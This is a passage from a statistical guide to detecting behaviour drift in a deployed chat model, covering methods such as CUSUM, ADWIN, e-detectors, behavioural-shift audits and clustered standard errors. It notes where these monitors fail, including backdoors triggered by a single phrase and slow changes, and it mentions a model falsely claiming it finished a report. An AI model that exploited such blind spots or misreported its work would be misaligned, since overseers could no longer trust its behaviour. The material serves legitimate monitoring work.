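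The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of alerts that are false. The operator sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with *i*/100 × 5%. The procedure then raises an alert for the last p-value that is below its limit and for all smaller ones. Suppose these are the five smallest:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
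| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

If all the remaining p-values are above their limits, Bonferroni gives one alert and Benjamini–Hochberg gives four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team that can investigate several alerts and accept an occasional false alarm. Its standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Both methods correct for only a single batch of tests, so repeating the batch every day creates further false alarms.

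Averaging all the behaviours into one score would avoid the problem, but it can hide a real change. If one of 20 behaviours rises from 1% to 1.5% and the others stay at 1%, the average rises only to 1.025%. If the behaviours are independent, *z* for weekly samples falls from 3.8 for that behaviour alone to about 0.9 for the average. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found this after fine-tuning two small open models on harmful advice. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly did.

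A compromise is to choose the most serious behaviours in advance and give them more of the error budget. The operator could test three behaviours across the whole service, each at the 1% level, and divide the remaining 2% among all the other tests. The total chance of a false alarm would still be at most 5%, and the weekly test for each of the three would have about 88% power.

### Significant changes and changes that matter

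With enough data, any test will find a difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male in an old sample of 100,000 and 50.5% male in a new one. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few banks would care about so small a change. Rabanser and colleagues even found a significant difference between the official training and test images in MNIST, partly because the handwritten sixes slanted slightly differently, but the difference did not harm the image classifier.

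One way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to check the model's accuracy on the examples that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently labels as new. An operator could grade those turns first. A high flagged rate among them would suggest that the shift matters, but it could not be used as an estimate of the rate for the whole service.

A standard measure of effect size does not solve the problem either. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose one that does not depend on sample size, and they treat values above 0.1 as important. The gender example scores 0.01, which correctly marks it as unimportant. But the invented service's rise from 1% to 1.5% scores only 0.05, although it means 5,000 more flagged turns a day. Distances between distributions also do not show the direction of a change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the size of a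 change but not whether it is desirable.

The operator therefore has to decide how large a change in each behaviour would matter. Potgieter and colleagues use the null hypothesis that no category's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, rather than that no share has moved at all. Their test raises an alert only if the data contradict this hypothesis. Suppose the operator tolerates a change of 0.25 percentage points. In the weekly comparison, the measured rise of 0.5 points exceeds the tolerance by 0.25 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. This is enough to conclude, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, that the rise is larger than the tolerance.

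The absence of an alert does not mean that the rate is stable. In the daily comparison, with a *z* of 1.4, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.2. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the change is too large until the data show otherwise. The operator sets bounds in advance, for example 0.25 points in either direction, and declares the rates equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each bound.)

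Showing equivalence within 0.25 points takes a lot of data. If the rate stays at 1%, the interval for daily samples extends about 0.52 points on each side, so they can never show it. The interval for weekly samples extends about 0.20 points on each side, and the test succeeds only about 35% of the time even though the rate hasn't changed. With 28 days of data in each sample, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

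Kaplan combines bounds of this kind with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. An operator can run a similar test by randomly splitting last week's graded turns in half and running the whole comparison on them. If, over many random splits, this produces alerts much more often than the chosen significance level, the calculation contains an error. But a random split spreads any unusual day evenly over both halves, so the test cannot show how much the rate normally varies from week to week. To measure that, the operator has to compare several pairs of past weeks in which no known change took place.

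## Detectors that watch the stream continuously

A two-sample test controls the chance of a false alarm for a single comparison. Monitoring a live service requires a comparison every day, and an operator who repeats an ordinary test often enough will eventually get a false alarm.

### Repeated looks

If an operator tests a fresh sample each day at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% within ten days and 79% within thirty. If the operator instead pools all turns since a launch and retests the growing total each day, the chance rises more slowly because consecutive totals overlap. It reaches about 19% after ten tests and 37% after 100, but still approaches 100% as testing continues.

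Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated continuous checking with yes-or-no data. They recomputed a standard lower confidence bound, which should be wrong 10% of the time, as the data grew to 1,000 observations. When they checked the bound once, it was wrong at the expected rate. When they checked it continuously, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point quickly passed 10%.

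One remedy is to divide the 5% among all future tests. If each day gets half the previous day's share, the significance level on day 20 is about 0.00000005. Shares proportional to 1/*day*² shrink more slowly, but still leave only about 0.00008 for day 20. Either way, the monitor becomes less sensitive the longer it runs.

A monitor that runs for years needs a different target, the average run length, which is the average time until the first false alarm if nothing changes. The operator chooses a tolerable value, such as a year, and looks for the method with the shortest detection delay for that value. The earlier rule of raising an alert at 34 flagged turns in a day is a useful benchmark, with about one false alarm a year and an average delay of four days.

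### CUSUM

The daily count resets every midnight. If it reaches 31 on Monday and 32 on Tuesday, neither day triggers an alert, although the two together are suspicious. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one day to the next.

The operator specifies a normal rate, here 1%, and a changed rate worth detecting, here 1.5%. Each graded turn adds the logarithm of how much more likely its result is under the changed rate:

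flagged: ln(0.015/0.010) = +0.405

not flagged: ln(0.985/0.990) = −0.0051

The score *S* starts at zero and never falls below it:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the value for turn *t*. One flag raises the score as much as 80 unflagged turns lower it. At the normal rate there are about 99 unflagged turns per flag, so the score keeps sinking back to zero. At 1.5% there are about 66, and it climbs. The floor matters because without it a quiet year would leave the score far below zero, and a real change would first have to make up that deficit.

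Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that alerting when *S* reaches ln(1/α) gives an average of at least 1/α turns between false alarms. The invented service grades 730,000 turns a year, so a threshold of ln 730,000, or about 13.5, guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms.

After the rise, the score gains on average 0.015 × 0.405 − 0.985 × 0.0051, or about 0.0011, per turn. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that a running likelihood ratio takes about (ln *b*)/μ observations to reach a threshold *b*, where μ is this average gain. That gives about 12,300 turns, or six days. The table shows the delay for other changes when the operator keeps the settings designed for 1.5%.

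| New flagged rate | Average change in score per turn | Turns to reach 13.5 | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2% | −0.0001 | no steady climb | – |
| 1.3% | +0.0003 | 49,000 | 25 |
| 1.5% | +0.0011 | 12,300 | 6 |
| 2.0% | +0.0031 | 4,300 | 2 |
| 3.0% | +0.0073 | 1,900 | 1 |

Six days is longer than the four days the simple daily count takes, because the guaranteed threshold is very cautious. If flags are independent and the normal rate is exactly 1%, the average time between false alarms is actually more than a thousand years, by a standard approximation. Lowering the threshold to about 6.4 reduces that average to one year, and the rise is then detected in about 5,000 turns, or two and a half days. When both rates are known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

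The lower threshold is sensitive to errors in the assumed normal rate. If the true rate is 1.1%, false alarms come about every two months. With a threshold of 13.5, they would still be several years apart.

### Page–Hinkley and DDM

The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM but does not need a known normal rate. It adds up how far each observation lies above the running average, minus a small allowance, and raises an alert when the sum exceeds its lowest point by more than a set threshold. The operator has to choose the allowance and the threshold by trial. The test can miss a slow change because the change gradually becomes part of the running average.

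The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, tracks the error rate of a classifier. After *i* examples with error rate *p*, it calculates *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*) and remembers the values of *p* and *s* from the moment when *p* + *s* was lowest. It gives a warning when

*p* + *s* ≥ *p*min + 2*s*min,

and declares drift when the 2 becomes a 3. The program then trains a new model on the examples since the warning.

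DDM needs the true label for every example because it calculates how often the classifier is wrong. A chat service has no such labels, so it has to use the grader's flags in place of errors. True labels can also arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that card fraud takes days or weeks to confirm. In his tests on about 590,000 transactions, monitoring without labels detected every change that affected the inputs, but it never detected a change that affected only how the inputs related to fraud.

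DDM is a poor fit for rare flags for two reasons. Its formula relies on an approximation for samples of more than 30, but at a flagged rate of 1%, there is a 74% chance that the first 30 turns contain no flag. Both stored values are then zero, and the next flag counts as drift. A long warm-up period avoids this. DDM also averages over everything since the last detected change. After 28 days at a steady 1%, it would take about six days to detect the rise to 1.5%, but after a full year, about 18 days. Gama and colleagues tested it mostly on much larger changes, such as artificial data in which the correct answers were suddenly reversed.

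### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, needs neither a known normal rate nor a fixed window length. For each new result, the program takes these steps:

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with *n*₀ results and a newer part with *n*₁, and compare their averages. Repeat for every possible split.
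3. If the averages differ by more than a limit ε for any split, drop the oldest results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no split exceeds its limit.

The limit depends on the sizes of the two parts. Let *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁, *m* = 1/(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) and δ′ = δ/*n*, where δ is the error level that the operator sets. The basic version is

ε = √((1/(2*m*)) × ln(4/δ′)).

This works for any values between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a rate of 50%. Rare flags vary far less, and a second version uses the variance σ² measured in the window:

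ε = √((2/*m*) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3*m*)) × ln(2/δ′).

Suppose the older part holds a week of turns at 1% and the newer part a week at 1.5%, with δ = 0.002. Then *n*₀ and *n*₁ are both 14,000 and *m* is 7,000. The basic limit is about 3.6 percentage points and the variance-aware one is about 0.9. Both exceed the half-point rise, so ADWIN misses it with either limit. The two-proportion test detected the same rise 96% of the time because it made a single comparison, whereas ADWIN's limits must hold for thousands of splits and use inequalities that are valid for any sample size.

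A longer history helps. With a year of turns at 1% in the window, the variance-aware limit drops to half a percentage point after about 22,000 new turns, or 11 days. That is nearly twice as long as CUSUM takes with its cautious threshold, but ADWIN also detects decreases and doesn't require guessing either rate in advance.

Checking every split of a long window would take a lot of memory and computation. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes how ADWIN groups older results into buckets of exponentially growing size and stores only each bucket's sum and variance. ADWIN checks only the splits that fall between buckets.

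If the average has not changed, ADWIN guarantees that the chance of a false cut is at most δ at each check. With δ = 0.002 and a check after each of 2,000 graded turns a day, that allows up to four false cuts a day on average. The actual number is far lower because the limits are conservative, but an operator who wants a useful guarantee can check once a day, which allows at most one false cut every 500 days on average.

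### Testing by betting

Another family of methods treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each graded turn, the program multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the turn is flagged and by 0.985/0.99 = 0.99495 if it is not. At a flagged rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 0.99495 = 1,

so the bet is fair. No strategy for deciding when to stop can make the expected wealth greater than 1. A process with this property is an e-process, and large values are evidence that the rate has risen.

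By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that an e-process ever reaches a threshold of 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The average wealth on stopping is at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 can therefore check after every turn, for as long as they like, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

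This suits a test that starts at a known moment, such as the release of a new version. If the rate is 1.5% from the first turn, the wealth reaches 20 after about 2,700 turns, or a day and a half. It works badly when the change comes much later. The wealth tends to shrink while the rate is normal, and after 100 days it would be around *e*⁻¹⁹². Making up that loss would take nearly three months at 1.5%.

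### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet at every turn. A new bettor arrives with each graded turn, carrying a stake of 1, and bets on all later turns. After *n* turns the bettors have brought in *n* units, and because the bets are fair, their total wealth averages *n* or less. If the operator stops when the total reaches 730,000, at least 730,000 bettors must have arrived on average, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 730,000 turns. An e-detector is a running measure whose expected value at any stopping time is no greater than the expected number of turns.

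CUSUM is the e-detector that follows only the richest bettor, and the score *S* is the logarithm of that bettor's wealth. It ignores everyone else's money, which is why its guaranteed threshold is so cautious. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up all the bettors' wealth, and the program can update it in one step:

*M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1),

where *L*ₜ is 1.5 for a flagged turn and 0.99495 otherwise. With an alert at 730,000, this version has the same one-year guarantee as CUSUM at 13.5 but detects the rise in roughly 5,600 turns, or just under three days. Shin and colleagues recommend it over CUSUM when the operator has no reliable way to work out a lower threshold.

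The guarantee holds as long as the next turn's chance of a flag, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 1%, because the expected multiplier is then at most 1. The turns don't have to be independent or identically distributed. However, turns from the same user can break the condition if one flag raises the chance of another above 1%.

The operator also has to choose which increase to design the detector for. An average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the program can run five of them, designed for rates between 1.2% and 3%, and raise an alert when their average reaches 730,000. The average reaches this threshold by the time any one of them reaches five times that value. For the CUSUM version at 1.5%, the extra delay is at most about 1,500 turns, or three-quarters of a day. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of detectors needed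 depends on the threshold and on how far apart the normal and changed distributions are.

### Betting on a specific change

CUSUM on the overall flagged rate reacts the same way to traffic drift and a behaviour change, since either can raise the rate to 1.5%.

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) studies bets that depend on the input. Before monitoring starts, the operator writes down how likely each outcome is for each input, both normally and after the suspected change. The resulting e-process is valid for any sequence of inputs, and traffic drift alone does not make it grow on average.

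For the invented service, the operator could bet that the flagged rate for long tasks has risen from 5.5% to 10.5% while the rate for other turns has stayed at 0.5%. A flagged long task multiplies the wealth by 10.5/5.5 = 1.91, an unflagged long task multiplies it by 0.895/0.945 = 0.947, and any other turn leaves it unchanged. If users bring more long tasks but the model handles them as before, the bet stays fair. If the model gets worse at them, the CUSUM version reaches 13.5 after about 7,000 turns instead of 12,300, because the other turns no longer add noise.

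To use this bet, the operator has to know which turns are long tasks and how often each kind of task is normally flagged. The bet would also miss a problem that affects only short tasks. Choi cautions that crossing the threshold supports the proposed change over the old model but doesn't identify the cause. A grader that had become stricter about long tasks could produce the same evidence.

### A test for behavioural shift

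Betting can also compare two versions of a model directly. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), the operator sends the same prompts to an old and a new version, and a function scores each response from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. Because the prompts are the same, a change in what users ask cannot trigger an alert.

A small neural network φ places the bets. It learns from earlier batches which scores are more typical of the old version than of the new one. For each prompt, the program then multiplies the wealth by the betting score

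(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score))/*e*^ε.

If φ gives 0.1 for the old version's score and −0.1 for the new one's, the numerator is 1.2 and the wealth grows by about 20%. If the two versions have the same score distribution, the difference between their φ values averages zero and the bet is fair. The program trains φ only on past batches, so the bet is fixed before the new scores arrive.

The tolerance ε allows for small differences, and setting it to zero makes any difference count as a change. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two score distributions as the largest average difference that any network of this kind could detect. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than *e*^ε. The wealth then does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

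The main experiment used ten checkpoints each of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, all fine-tuned to remove their safety training. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of their responses. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered checkpoints.

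When each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. Each rate comes from 24 runs, so a rate below 5% means at most one false positive. One false positive in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the experiment.

They also tested tolerance on five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. At ε = 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test flagged all five versions in every run. It detected changes less often as ε approached each version's true distance from the original. For one version, at two settings where the test should not have flagged a change, it gave three false positives in 24 runs. At a true rate of 5%, three or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and the distances were estimates,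 so this does not contradict the guarantee.

The abstract reports detection with hundreds of prompts, but the number needed depends on the size of the change. For a flagged rate that rises from 1% to 1.5%, even the best possible bet would need about 5,900 prompts to reach a wealth of 20, assuming the two versions' flags are independent. Richter and colleagues state that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers.

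### Alerts for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the earlier idea of a tolerance to continuous monitoring. Their method alerts only when a chosen measure of harm has increased by more than that tolerance. The measure can be any loss with a fixed range, such as 1 for a flagged turn and 0 for any other.

The method first calculates an upper confidence bound on the loss in the reference sample. As new results arrive, it calculates a lower bound on the current loss that remains valid however often the operator checks it. It produces an alert when

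lower bound on current loss > upper bound on reference loss + tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The operator can turn this into a continuous detector by starting a new test at every turn, as e-detectors start new bets. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/0.05, or 20 turns, by a 1971 result of Lorden's, so a useful detector needs a much smaller error level for each test.

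Suppose the reference sample is 56,000 turns with a flagged rate of 1%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 0.25 points. The upper bound on the reference rate is about 1.08%, so the lower bound on the current rate has to exceed 1.33% to trigger an alarm. If the true rate is 1.5%, an ordinary confidence interval would need about 20,000 graded turns to be narrow enough for this, and one that allows continuous checking would need more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

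Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, looking for a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although a person would hardly notice it. In a second test on photographs, they measured how often a set of suggested labels included the correct one. Only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced that rate by more than their tolerance of five points.

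### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales test exchangeability by betting against it. For each new turn, the program calculates a score for how unusual the turn is, then finds *p*, the share of turns so far (including the new one) that score at least as high. It breaks ties at random. If the turns are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank, so *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

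A simple bet that recent turns have become more unusual multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − *p*. A turn in the top 2% (*p* = 0.02) multiplies it by 1.48, and one with *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1 if *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The operator doesn't need a known normal rate or a separate reference sample. Shin and colleagues show that these bets can also be used in an e-detector, with the same minimum average time between false alarms.

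Solozobov cites 2025 work by Prinster and colleagues as a promising way to use these methods to monitor deployed AI, and mentions an extension that weights the observations. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the standard method raises an alarm at any departure from i.i.d. data, harmful or not, and that its results depend heavily on the choice of score. The signal also fades after a change, as it does with a moving reference.

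### What each detector assumes

The guarantees rest on different assumptions about the stream before a change.

| Method | Assumption while nothing has changed | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM with a calculated threshold | I.i.d. flags at a known rate | Chosen average time between false alarms |
| DDM | I.i.d. errors | No proven limit on false alarms |
| ADWIN | Independent values between 0 and 1 with a constant average | Chance of a false cut at most δ per check |
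| CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors | Chance of a flag at most 1%, given all earlier turns | At least 1/α turns between false alarms, on average |
| Input-based bets | Correct chance of a flag for each input, given all earlier turns | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α |
| Behavioural-shift test | Independently drawn prompts and score distributions within ε | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α |
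| Harmful-shift monitoring | I.i.d. reference sample, independent current turns and a loss with a fixed range | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most δ |
| Conformal test martingales | Exchangeable turns | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α |

Some confidence bounds for harmful-shift monitoring also require the current turns to have a constant average. Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound when the average may drift.

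In the earlier example, the flagged rate was 1.1% on weekdays and 0.75% at weekends. These turns are not exchangeable, so a conformal method may detect a change every weekend even though the model behaves as before. The e-detector's condition also fails at a limit of 1%, but the operator can fix this by raising the limit to 1.1%. With that limit, CUSUM with a threshold of 13.5 takes about 20,000 turns to detect a rate of 1.5%, or ten days instead of six.

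## When logs from many users can be treated as independent

An operator can use 2,000 graded turns from a day's log to estimate what share of all its turns the grader would flag. The same turns can also help show whether the process behind the log has changed, meaning the users, what they ask and the system that answers them. Only this second use requires assumptions about how the turns in the log depend on one another.

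For the first question, the log is a fixed list and the operator's draw is the only random event, so the usual formula holds. If the log contains 10,000 turns that the grader would flag, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points whether those turns come from 10,000 different users or from one automated account.

For the second question, the log is one random outcome, because the same process could have produced a log with different users and requests. If all million turns were independent, the rate in the whole log would have a standard error of 0.01 points. If one account can add thousands of bad turns at once, the rate varies much more from log to log, and a test that assumes independence will flag an ordinary day as a change.

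### Which population the error bar describes

Economists often widen their standard errors when observations fall into clusters whose members are alike. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that this choice should depend on how the data came about, and that likeness within clusters is not enough to justify it. The adjustment is justified if the researcher has data from only some of the clusters, or if a treatment was given to whole clusters at a time.

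One simulation used a population of 10,000,000 units in 100 clusters and sampled each unit with a probability of 1%. A treatment raised the outcome in half the clusters and lowered it in the other half. In one sample, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary standard error was 0.004. Over 10,000 samples, the ordinary standard error gave accurate confidence intervals, while the clustered one gave intervals that were far too wide. Every sample included all 100 clusters, so the set of clusters observed did not vary by chance. If the 100 clusters had been a small sample from a large population of clusters, the clustered standard error would have been the right one.

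Which case applies depends on what the operator wants to know and cannot be determined from the data. The log contains every cluster needed to find the rate among this week's users, but an operator who wants to know whether the model has changed is using those users as a sample of everyone who might have used it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats the test questions in AI evaluations as draws from a much larger, unseen population.

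Published benchmarks do not always make clear which sources of variation their intervals cover. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard cover only the variation between reruns of those tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the intervals do not overlap. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that runs the agent), and found that they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

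Time adds a further difficulty, because the operator sees only one history. In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) describe a process that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random moment. At any moment the chance of +1 is one half, so nothing changes in the usual statistical sense, yet every history contains a switch. They also show that taking more points from one history brings the estimate closer to the average of that history, which may differ from the average of the process. An operator who grades more of Tuesday's turns therefore learns more about Tuesday, but not how different an ordinary Wednesday might be.

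### When a larger sample makes the test worse

Suppose the invented service's true daily rate varies around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, independently from day to day, while the model stays the same. With 2,000 turns a day, the two-proportion test uses a standard error of 0.31 points for the difference between two days. The actual standard deviation of that difference is √(0.31² + 2 × 0.2²), or about 0.42 points. The table shows how this affects a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

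| Turns graded per day | Standard error that the test uses | Real standard deviation of the difference | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.31 points | 0.42 points | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 0.32 points | 38% |
| 100,000 | 0.04 points | 0.29 points | 76% |

Grading more of each log reduces the sampling error but not the rate's ordinary variation between logs, so the test becomes more likely to flag unimportant differences. In most of these alerts, the two logs did have different rates, but that difference is not evidence that the process has changed.

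Dividing by the real standard deviation restores the 5% rate. Grading more turns each day helps little, because a rise of 0.5 points is 1.2 standard deviations with 2,000 turns a day and only 1.7 with 100,000. Spreading the grading over more days works better. If the operator compares one week with another at 2,000 turns a day, the same rise is about 3.1 standard deviations.

Messing found a similar effect with another cause. Three language models used five different prompts to grade 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on two models' answers. An ordinary 95% confidence interval from one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target value, the average over all graders and prompts, only 78% of the time. As the sample grew, the estimate converged on the average for that one grader and prompt instead. An April 2026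 version of the paper reported that the ordinary standard error was 43% too low in a test of safety grading, where the graders' disagreement over particular items made up 44% of the total variance.

This error comes from the choice of grader and prompt, so grouping turns by user would not correct it. As with the grader errors discussed earlier, much of it cancels when both periods have the same grader and prompt.

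### Where dependence comes from

Turns in one conversation share a history. If the model has claimed to have finished a report, it may repeat the claim each time the user asks about it. Turns from one account also share a person or a program with settled habits. Suppose a new account brings 2% of the invented service's turns and 30% of them end in a flag. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%,

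with the model unchanged. A daily sample of 2,000 would contain about 32 flagged turns, more than the 28 that trigger an alert under the daily rule described earlier.

Automated requests are correlated when they come from the same template or job. On the corporate platform that Tsymboi and colleagues describe, one model handles 116 million requests a month from over 200 applications. If an application's developers edit its template, hundreds of thousands of requests can change at once, so the number of independent sources is closer to 200 than to 116 million.

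Other causes affect many users at once. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the examples of search engines, which receive surges of similar queries after a news story, and food delivery services, whose orders depend on the weather. Different age groups may also use an application at different times of the week. Cobb and Van Looveren consider departures from i.i.d. data to be the norm in practice.

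Users also adapt to the answers they receive, so turns that are far apart in the log can be dependent. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request several times, which creates a run of similar turns. A user who learns that the model handles long tasks badly may stop sending them, which lowers the flagged rate weeks later.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike two turns from the same user are, from 0 (no more alike than turns from different users) to 1 (identical). If 1% of all turns are flagged and ρ is 0.2, then when one of a user's turns is flagged, another turn from that user has a 1% + 0.2 × 99% = 20.8% chance of being flagged.

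If every user in the sample contributes *m* turns, the total for one user has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

When the operator grades all ten turns of 200 users and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.37 points, and the 2,000 turns give about as much precision as 710 independent ones, which is the effective sample size. The larger error applies to both questions because the operator sampled users rather than turns. An operator who sampled new users each day and used the ordinary formula to compare two days would get false alarms about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

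Correlation between turns from the same user has little effect on a uniform sample of 2,000 turns from 100,000 equally active users. For each sampled turn, the sample contains on average only about 0.018 other turns from the same user. Substituting 0.018 for *m* − 1 gives a design effect of 1.004.

The design effect of a uniform sample can be much larger when more of the log is graded or when some accounts produce much more traffic than others. If an automated grader scores all million turns, each user again contributes ten, and the design effect for the second question returns to 2.8. The average number of companions is about *n* × Σ *s*², where *s* is an account's share of the traffic. If ten accounts each produce 2% of the turns, a sample of 2,000 has a design effect of about 2.6 and an effective size of about 770. Grading 100,000 turns would raise the effective size only to about 1,230.

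Miller's measurements on three tests show how much ρ can vary. Each cluster is a set of questions about the same passage, or translations of the same maths problem. The last column gives the ρ that would produce the ratio if all clusters were the same size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
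| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The value of ρ for users of a chat service may fall outside this range, so the operator has to measure it from pairs of turns by the same user. A uniform sample of 2,000 turns contains only about 18 such pairs. Miller recommends sampling whole clusters when a subsample is used to estimate the variance, and taking every turn from 200 users gives 9,000 pairs. The estimate will still be rough, because it depends on about 20 flagged turns.

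### Errors calculated from whole users

A cluster-robust standard error allows for the correlation without a separate estimate of ρ. Miller's formula amounts to these steps:

1. For each user, count the flagged turns and subtract the number expected at the overall rate.
2. Square each result and add the squares over all users.
3. Take the square root and divide it by the total number of graded turns.

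If 200 users have ten graded turns each and 20 turns are flagged in all, the measured rate is 1% and the expected number of flags per user is 0.1. If the 20 flags belong to 20 different users, the squared deviations from 0.1 add up to 20 × 0.9² + 180 × 0.1² = 18, and the standard error is √18/2,000, or 0.21 percentage points. If they belong to four users with five flags each, the sum is 4 × 4.9² + 196 × 0.1² = 98, and the standard error is 0.49 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that provides clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations.

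Resampling is an alternative when there is no simple formula for the statistic's standard error. The program draws 200 users from the 200 with replacement, keeps all of each chosen user's turns, recalculates the statistic and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. Kaplan applies the same idea to test questions with six paraphrases each, resampling whole questions.

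A permutation test can also keep each user's turns together. If each user appears in only one period, the program shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among users. If the same users appear in both periods, the program either swaps the old and new turns or leaves them in place, choosing at random with equal probability for each user.

Following the same users through both periods can cancel out their habits. Abadie and colleagues give the traditional correction, by Kloek and Moulton, for the variance of an estimated difference:

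1 + ρ × ρ*W* × (average number of observations per cluster).

Here ρ*W* measures how similar a cluster's members are in group membership. It is 1 if all of a user's turns come from the same period and near 0 if every user's turns are split evenly between periods. In the second case, the correction almost disappears, but this can be misleading. In their simulation, the treatment raised outcomes in some clusters and lowered them in others. Both correlations were about 0.001, yet the clustered standard error was 25 times the ordinary one. A new model version that helps some users and harms others would have the same effect. To generalise to other users, the operator should calculate each user's own change and apply a clustered formula to those differences, such as the version Miller gives.

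The operator also has to choose the unit to cluster by. If 50 employees of one company run the same template, the company is a better cluster than the employee. But Abadie and colleagues show that clustering too coarsely can make standard errors unnecessarily large, even in large samples.

### Few or very large clusters

These standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this approach with fewer than a few hundred data points. When turns are clustered, this minimum applies to the number of independent clusters, so a company with six business customers has only six data points, even if each customer sends a million turns.

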